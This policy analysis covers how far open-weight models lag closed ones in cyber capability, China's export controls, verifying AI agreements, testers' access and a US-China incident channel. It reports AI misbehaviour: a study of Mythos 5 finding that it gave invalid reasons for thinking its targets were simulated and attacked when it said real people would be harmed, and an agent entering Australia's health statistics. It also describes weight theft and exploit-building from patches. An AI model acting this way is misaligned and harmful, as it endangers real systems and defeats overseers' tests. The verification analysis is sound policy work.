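Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. The estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is based on a version of Epoch's capability index that covers only cybersecurity. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, compared with 157 for a closed model from March and 162 for one from April. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

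Timing explains part of the difference from Raschka. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights about seven weeks earlier, when the same method would have given a lag of about five months. Epoch also made its estimate before the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro could be downloaded.

The evidence is mixed on whether open models are weaker at hacking than at other work. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was stronger at hacking than at other work, as the table shows.

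| Source | Open model | What the tests cover | Lag | When the count stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days | 3 December |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months | The model's release in June |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months | The model's release in June |

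The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so estimates that rely on them probably understate the lag.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of four to seven months for two models from the first half of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try hard to get the best out of them.

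AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is its most relevant result for a negotiator. It found that the two models did about equally well on three simulated networks and that neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 is one of the two models that Washington barred foreigners from using in June. About five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, anyone could download a model that roughly matched it, at least on those networks.

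Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models made restricting access pointless. He was early, since Epoch still scored the best open model below the original Mythos Preview in October. But he was off by only months, and a delay that short is of little help to anyone planning a treaty.

### Beijing's part in the lag

Raschka's figure also depends on what developers choose to publish. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. A government could require a much longer delay.

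China took a step in that direction on 16 October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports.

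The draft is almost the reverse of the June order. Washington stopped foreigners from using models that stayed on American computers, whereas Beijing would let foreigners use Chinese models but control transfers of the technology itself. The Chinese approach makes more sense if the aim is to keep control of the technology.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, but few developers would have published those anyway. The simplified licences could matter more, because if a developer needs one before publishing new weights, officials can delay or refuse it. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that the authorities had talked to the companies that make China's most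 advanced models about limiting foreign access to them. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the final rules will show how strictly Beijing wants to limit exports.

American access is therefore worth more if China stops publishing its best models, but not a great deal more. Amazon published an American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December, and Raschka puts it 177 days behind the closed frontier. If every Chinese model had vanished two days later, open models would have been about six months behind at most. To widen that gap, the US government would also have to restrain American companies. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that the government considered a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it.

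### What a defender can do with the time

The table compares two cases for the earlier example of a bank that needs six months to search and repair its code with a frontier model. In the first, the bank gets access on the day the closed model comes out. In the second, it has to wait three months, roughly as long as the EU's cybersecurity agency waited for Mythos 5. Both cases assume that attackers get a comparable model only when an open-weight one appears.

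| Lag | Access on the first day | Access after three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Exposed for three months | Exposed for six months |
| 7 months | Finishes one month early | Exposed for two months |
| 12 months | Finishes six months early | Finishes three months early |

With a three-month lag, the bank that waits gains nothing from its special access, because it could download an open model on the same day. Even the bank with immediate access can't finish in time, so it should start with the systems that strangers can reach over the internet. With a twelve-month lag, both banks finish, and a few months of diplomatic argument over access do little harm.

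The first Mythos model gave defenders a lead of about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that approved users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. That is a good result for five months, but a flaw that has been found must still be fixed on everyone's computer.

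The last step can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to build working attacks on six consecutive versions of the browser, each in under two days. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. A defender who publishes a fix near the end of the lag may point attackers to the flaw just as they get a model that can exploit it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them quickly.

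### A short lead in a long bargain

A single model with a seven-month lead would be exclusive for about an eighth of a five-year agreement. A sensible government would not accept years of inspections in return for that. It would ask for each new model as it came out, to stay a few months ahead of what anyone could download.

At the doubling rate the UN panel estimated, a three-month lead means that agents can complete software tasks about 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The multiple is about 2 to 3.4 for a seven-month lead and 3.3 to 8 for a twelve-month lead. Even a three-month lead might be valuable to a bank under attack.

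Free open-weight models also weaken the penalty for breaking commitments. In the earlier example of a fairly reliable supplier, access was worth 10 a year, and a country that lost it after the first year gave up about 59 in later benefits. If the country can download a model worth 7 a year, it loses only 3 a year, or about 18 in all. A country that could gain 20 by breaking its commitments would then do so, although it would have kept them if it had no free model to fall back on.

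Withholding access can also lose its effect sooner because it pushes countries towards other models. RUSI expects countries that fear another cut-off to rely more on open models, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Those countries will hire staff and write software around the Chinese models, so an American offer will have to be even better to win them back.

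### What stays scarce

Supporters of a trade can answer that the United States can offer computing power as well as models, and that data centres, unlike open-weight models, cannot be downloaded. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, close to the UN panel's figure for the largest supercomputers. A government that wants to check every ministry's code each week needs many chips even if the model is free.

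This is a good argument for bargaining over computing power, and those bargains could last for years, but it is a weaker argument for expecting restricted models to keep their value. Scarce computing may slow defenders more than attackers, because breaking into one network takes far less computing than defending thousands. In AISI's tests, one long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled.

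Updates also stay scarce. By the time an open model catches up with a closed one, the closed model's developer usually has a better one. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull further ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users, which the publisher of a downloaded model mostly doesn't see.

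The figures so far don't settle whether closed models will keep their lead. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of tasks they can complete, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That projection is a weak basis for a treaty, because one strong closed release could invalidate it.

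Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, a slight increase.

### Finding out whether the lead lasts

Most of the disagreement about the lag comes from people using different tests on different days. An AI security institute could remove much of it by keeping one large set of tests secret and running it on every leading model, including restricted ones like Mythos, on the day each comes out. After two years it would have a series of lag measurements from tests that no developer could have trained for. A bargain that relied on withholding models would have little to offer if the lag stayed near three months, but much more if it grew towards a year.

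A second trial could measure how much the lead of restricted models over open-weight ones would help those seeking access. Researchers would assign banks at random to use either the newest restricted model or the best open-weight one, with the same computing power and staff time. After six months, they would count the serious flaws each bank had repaired. If the two groups did about equally well, governments would do better to bargain over computing power and engineers than over access to restricted models.

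Chinese developers often offer a model over the internet first and publish its weights later. Outsiders can measure this delay to see whether China's final export rules lengthen it. Z.ai waited two weeks to publish the weights of GLM-5.3. If such delays reach six months once the rules take effect, China will have shown that it can help keep frontier models scarce, and the United States will need China's agreement for any bargain that depends on withholding them.

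## Can control standards be checked without access to the models?

If China's new export rules delay the publication of model weights, anyone can measure the delay by checking when the files become available to download. Most control standards apply to work inside a company, where a foreign government sees much less. If a government could check those standards only by running the model, an agreement on standards would have to include access for evaluators, even though MacCarthy and Schonander want negotiators to leave access off the agenda. A government doesn't need to use the model to check how well a developer guards its weights, but it can't find out how dangerous an unreleased model is unless somebody it trusts runs it.

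### Three standards, four kinds of evidence

The table lists what a foreign government could learn about a release threshold, a weight-security rule and a duty to report incidents.

| Standard | From documents | Through an interface | On a visit | From computing records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release threshold | The score the developer reports | Proof of some breaches, after release | The score, if the developer runs the right model | Whether the developer trained a model large enough to need testing |
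| Weight-security rule | The defences the developer describes | Almost nothing | Who can copy the weights, and how easily | Whether large files left the data centre |
| Incident report | The developer's account | Whether the model repeats the behaviour | Original logs and interviews with staff | Whether the agent's traffic fits the account |

Published documents are the easiest evidence to obtain. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a Norwegian research centre, compares the system card (the technical report that a developer publishes on a model and its tests) with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. It examines how far outsiders could verify the claims, but the reviewers did not test the models. A review like this can catch a missing test or a vague method but not a false score, because a false score looks the same on paper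 as a true one.

Officials who rely on documents also learn more about developers that behave well than about those that don't. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Foreign officials could see that OpenAI had acted on a bad result, but not whether another developer had got the same result and released its model anyway.

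A government can use a released model in the ordinary way to prove that its developer broke a limit, but not that it complied. Suppose a rule forbids releasing any model that can complete more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks. If a foreign tester gets the public version to complete 35, the developer has broken the rule. If the tester gets it to complete only ten, the model may be within the limit, or its safeguards may have blocked requests that an attacker would know how to rephrase.

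Chinese compliance is easier to check than American compliance because CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without its safeguards, as it did with GLM-5.2. No Chinese laboratory can do that with Mythos. But CAISI gets the model only once everyone else has it, and by then nobody can recall it.

Inspectors could watch a developer run an agreed test before release. They would learn the score without taking the model away, but they would need to know that the developer was testing the model it planned to sell rather than a weaker one.

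Weight security is easier to check. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), told The Guardian that the leading companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). An inspector could test that claim without querying the models, by finding out which employees can copy the weights and hiring people to try to steal them.

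Computing records would also help inspectors detect the theft of a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up a terabyte. A thief who copied it in an hour would send about 280 megabytes a second, which should stand out in a record of the data centre's traffic. A thief who hid it among ordinary answers at 100 kilobytes a second would need about 116 days, and inspectors could easily miss such slow copying.

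A government can learn what happened from an incident report more easily than why it happened. When a model acted outside the bounds of a British test in July 2026, researchers investigated by running it again in simulated copies of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A foreign government that had only the logs, including the model's own reasoning, might therefore accept a bad explanation. It could still repair its network, because that mainly requires knowing which machines the model reached.

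### What verification research has achieved

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem of checking a large AI programme into four parts. An inspecting country has to establish that:

1. the models and outputs that a developer declares came from the computations it describes;
2. those models meet the rule, for example by scoring below a threshold;
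3. the known data centres did no other work;
4. nobody is hiding a data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of evidence, any of which could in principle cover all four parts. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Countries could use these with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. They expect cheats to be able to get around the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems.

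Using several methods helps less if they fail for the same reason. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and spies each have an even chance of missing a breach. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in eight. But whistleblowing and interviews both fail if employees are too frightened of their government to speak to anyone. If those two methods always fail together, and spies still fail independently, the chance of missing the breach rises to one in four.

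Baker and colleagues also consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. A developer that strips the safeguards from an existing model may need far fewer chips, so this kind of verification would miss it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed design for recording traffic without revealing it. The design relies on hashes, short codes calculated from messages. Different messages give different hashes, but nobody can work backwards from a hash to the message.

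1. A device on the cables between the data centre and the outside world calculates a hash of each message. It also rewrites details, such as timing, in which the operator could hide information.
2. The inspecting country receives the hashes. The operator sees a copy of the same signal and can confirm that it contains nothing else.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes, and the operator sends the matching messages to a secure facility.
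4. The facility repeats the computations and checks them against the rules, without showing the inspectors any messages.

The inspectors could check a small random sample of the records. If one record in 1,000 is false, a sample of 3,200 has about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of including at least one false record.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, a small fraction of the cost of a data centre. But they design only the recording equipment and leave the secure facility to others. The device would make it hard to send out the results of secret work done inside the data centre, provided that guards kept anyone from adding another cable or carrying out a disk, but it wouldn't stop the work itself.

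An inspector who suspects that a developer has swapped in a weaker model could ask for a cryptographic proof that an answer came from a particular model. Such proofs already exist, but they take hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes checking a sample of the model's internal calculations instead, because these differ between models that behave differently.

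They also describe a method for resolving conflicting answers from two computers. A referee can repeatedly halve the calculation to find the first step where the results differ, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. These methods should expose a crude substitution, but a developer that made only a slight change to its model might escape the sampling check because the traces would be similar.

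Governments may eventually be able to check compliance through the chips themselves. Some chips already have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can be used to confirm what code is running in it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that detailed checks of this kind are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although the technology is getting closer. For now, a foreign government that wants to check a release threshold needs evaluator access or has to trust somebody who has it.

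### What testers are entitled to

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint independent experts.

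| Arrangement | Basis | When testers see the model | If the developer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Published law | When information is inadequate or a serious risk needs investigation | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary, with a classified threshold | Up to 30 days before release | No penalty |
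| Britain's AISI | Voluntary | Often before release | No penalty |
| Joint tests by the network of institutes | Agreement among the institutes | After release, in the first two exercises | The institutes can choose another open model |

The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion. That is a strong reason to cooperate, but only for a developer that wants to sell in Europe. The EU would have much less power over the company if it offered its strongest model only to American customers.

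The international network of institutes has mostly avoided this problem by testing models that anyone could download. American, British and Singaporean experts led its first joint exercise in November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1. In the second, members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. These exercises are good practice in comparing methods, but not in persuading developers to grant access.

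In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested two closed models before their release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both developers and the US government had agreed to the tests.

A country without access might rely on American test results, but it would then need to trust the American testers. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI had recently begun giving informal reports to a White House office. CAISI is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. These reports don't mean that anyone changed a test result, but a foreign government can't rule that out if it has only the published result and can't run the test itself.

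### Britain waits its turn

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving Britain's AISI access to it. The Financial Times reports that no developer had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch, and The Next Web reports that comparable American organisations did get access. Days earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so this could have been one company's decision.

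On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

A senior American official said that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with allies. The official's explanation was "Because they're American companies" (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, City AM). The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but the official's claim could still be true if American agencies had tested it first.

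The security argument has some merit, because a model that finds a new flaw in American power stations is dangerous until engineers fix the flaw, and each extra tester adds to the risk of a leak. But Britain's AISI was looking for the same dangers, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said AISI had more capacity than CAISI. If the American testers missed something, Britain was one of the few countries with a good chance of catching it before release.

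The policy lasted only a few weeks after it became public. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher, also citing The Telegraph, adds that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately for the reversal, which also covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind. Butcher describes the original policy as an order, while Koopman and Stan call it a request. The distinction may have mattered little to Anthropic, which had fought the government over access all summer.

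AISI has since had at least some of the access it needs. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a test on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers don't get the models without those safeguards. But AISI's summary doesn't give the date it received GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, so the test is weak evidence that early access has returned.

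Britain wanted to check for itself how dangerous Mythos 5.1 was, not to use the model in its hospitals or banks. Washington still treated the request as a question of who could have American technology, and when. If close allies can't keep testing separate from access, the United States and China are unlikely to do so for a release threshold. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require it for models sold in Britain, but an American company could respond by delaying sales there.

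### An alarm with no instructions

Testing before release will miss some dangers, so governments also need to hear about failures. The September 2026 summit in Washington produced a US-China channel for AI incidents. Bessent, who had proposed it, said it would help relations between the two countries move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The institute that published *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

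By mid-November, neither the US nor the Chinese government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because an American agent that escapes into a Chinese power company's network may look exactly like an American cyberattack. Christopher LaRoche warned about this kind of misunderstanding in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes cites.

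A warning could prevent a dangerous response if China believed it, but a country that had launched a real attack would also want to call it an accident. To be believed, the United States might have to share logs or let Chinese experts see how the model behaved. The two countries could agree on the limits of that sharing much more easily before an incident than during one.

Governments settled many of these details for nuclear accidents in 1986. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States and China are both parties to it.

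| Question | 1986 convention | US-China AI channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What must a country report? | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and matter for another country's safety | "AI incidents", or "SI incidents" in the American text |
| Whom does it tell? | Countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | The other government |
| What does it say? | The time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, likely course and other details | Nothing published |
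| Who answers? | Contact points that each country has named, and one at the agency that is always available | Nothing published |
| What happens next? | Updates, and prompt answers to questions where practicable | Nothing published |

The convention still lets the country that had the accident decide whether the release is serious enough to report. It sets no penalty for failing to report, and countries can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. French experts traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied having had an accident, and no government has accepted responsibility.

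Other countries can detect a nuclear accident themselves from its radiation. With AI, the nearest equivalent is the log of a computer that an agent has entered, which may not show whose agent it was. The OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics in June 2026, according to EconoTimes, but the Australian public learned of it only in late September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

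A better channel would have a trigger that officials could apply in minutes, such as an agent entering a foreign network without permission. The first message could give the time and the systems affected, and the cause could follow. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, similarly recommends named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). But having a contact on paper isn't enough. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

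Governments also can't report what companies don't tell them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, noted in September that the proposed channel had no role for the private sector. The United States has since partly filled this gap. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The US government would still need to decide which of these reports to share with Beijing.

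### Objections to inspection

The Chinese government wants to keep its laboratories' weights and training secret, as Chatham House pointed out, and Lim and Kok report that it also opposes measures that could stop it from catching up. It has good reason to worry about espionage, because American inspectors who studied a Chinese laboratory's training methods would take that knowledge home.

The objection is weaker for models whose weights Chinese developers publish anyway. The same is true of incident reports and weight security, because inspectors can check much of both without seeing how a laboratory trains its models. For unreleased models, inspectors might eventually be able to use hashes and a secure facility to check a result without seeing the weights. China would still have to trust the equipment, which is why Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid any processor that both sides must trust.

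American developers have their own reasons to refuse Chinese testers. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of running campaigns to copy American models by distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. China called the accusation groundless. A Chinese institute that tested Mythos thoroughly would collect thousands of its answers, and Anthropic would have no reliable way to tell whether anyone used them for training. A neutral tester could reduce this risk by reporting only whether the model passed.

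Companies also resist inspections because they take time and expose trade secrets, even when the inspectors come from their own government. RUSI offers companies a reason to accept a shared standard. Without a standard, each developer has to negotiate access alone with governments that can threaten its business, as happened to Anthropic in June. A published limit on what testers may demand would give a company firmer grounds for refusing anything more.

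Even if a company agrees to be inspected, the inspectors must be able to test its models, and Chatham House says that most regulators lack the computing power and expertise to do this themselves. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, less than a major AI company spends in a week. Poorer countries will probably have to share an institute or rely on someone else's.

Baker and colleagues add that verification can be harmful if a government uses it to steal information or gain power over rivals. They would limit checks to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the equipment. Those limits would make inspections safer for the inspected country but also leave more places to cheat.

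### Testing the inspectors

A developer could help governments find out how much access they need to check a control standard. It would prepare 20 models, ten above an agreed danger threshold and ten below it, and try to make some of the dangerous ones look safe. Four teams would then sort the models. The first would get only documents, the second would use the models through an interface with safeguards on, the third would watch the developer run the tests, and the fourth would test the models freely. If the third team did nearly as well as the fourth, countries could agree on a release threshold without letting one another's testers use the models. If the third team did no better than guessing, which would get about ten right, countries would have to give evaluators access to the models to check a threshold.

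The traffic recorder needs a different trial. A company and two governments that distrust each other could install a prototype at one small data centre. One team would try to smuggle out a file the size of a model's weights, and another would try to use the recorder to steal the company's secrets. The design would be worth copying only if both teams failed.

The United States and China could test the incident channel without sharing anything sensitive. Each would send the other a mock alert, clearly marked as an exercise, at an unannounced time. They would record how long an official with authority to act took to reply, and whether that official classified the incident the same way the sender did.
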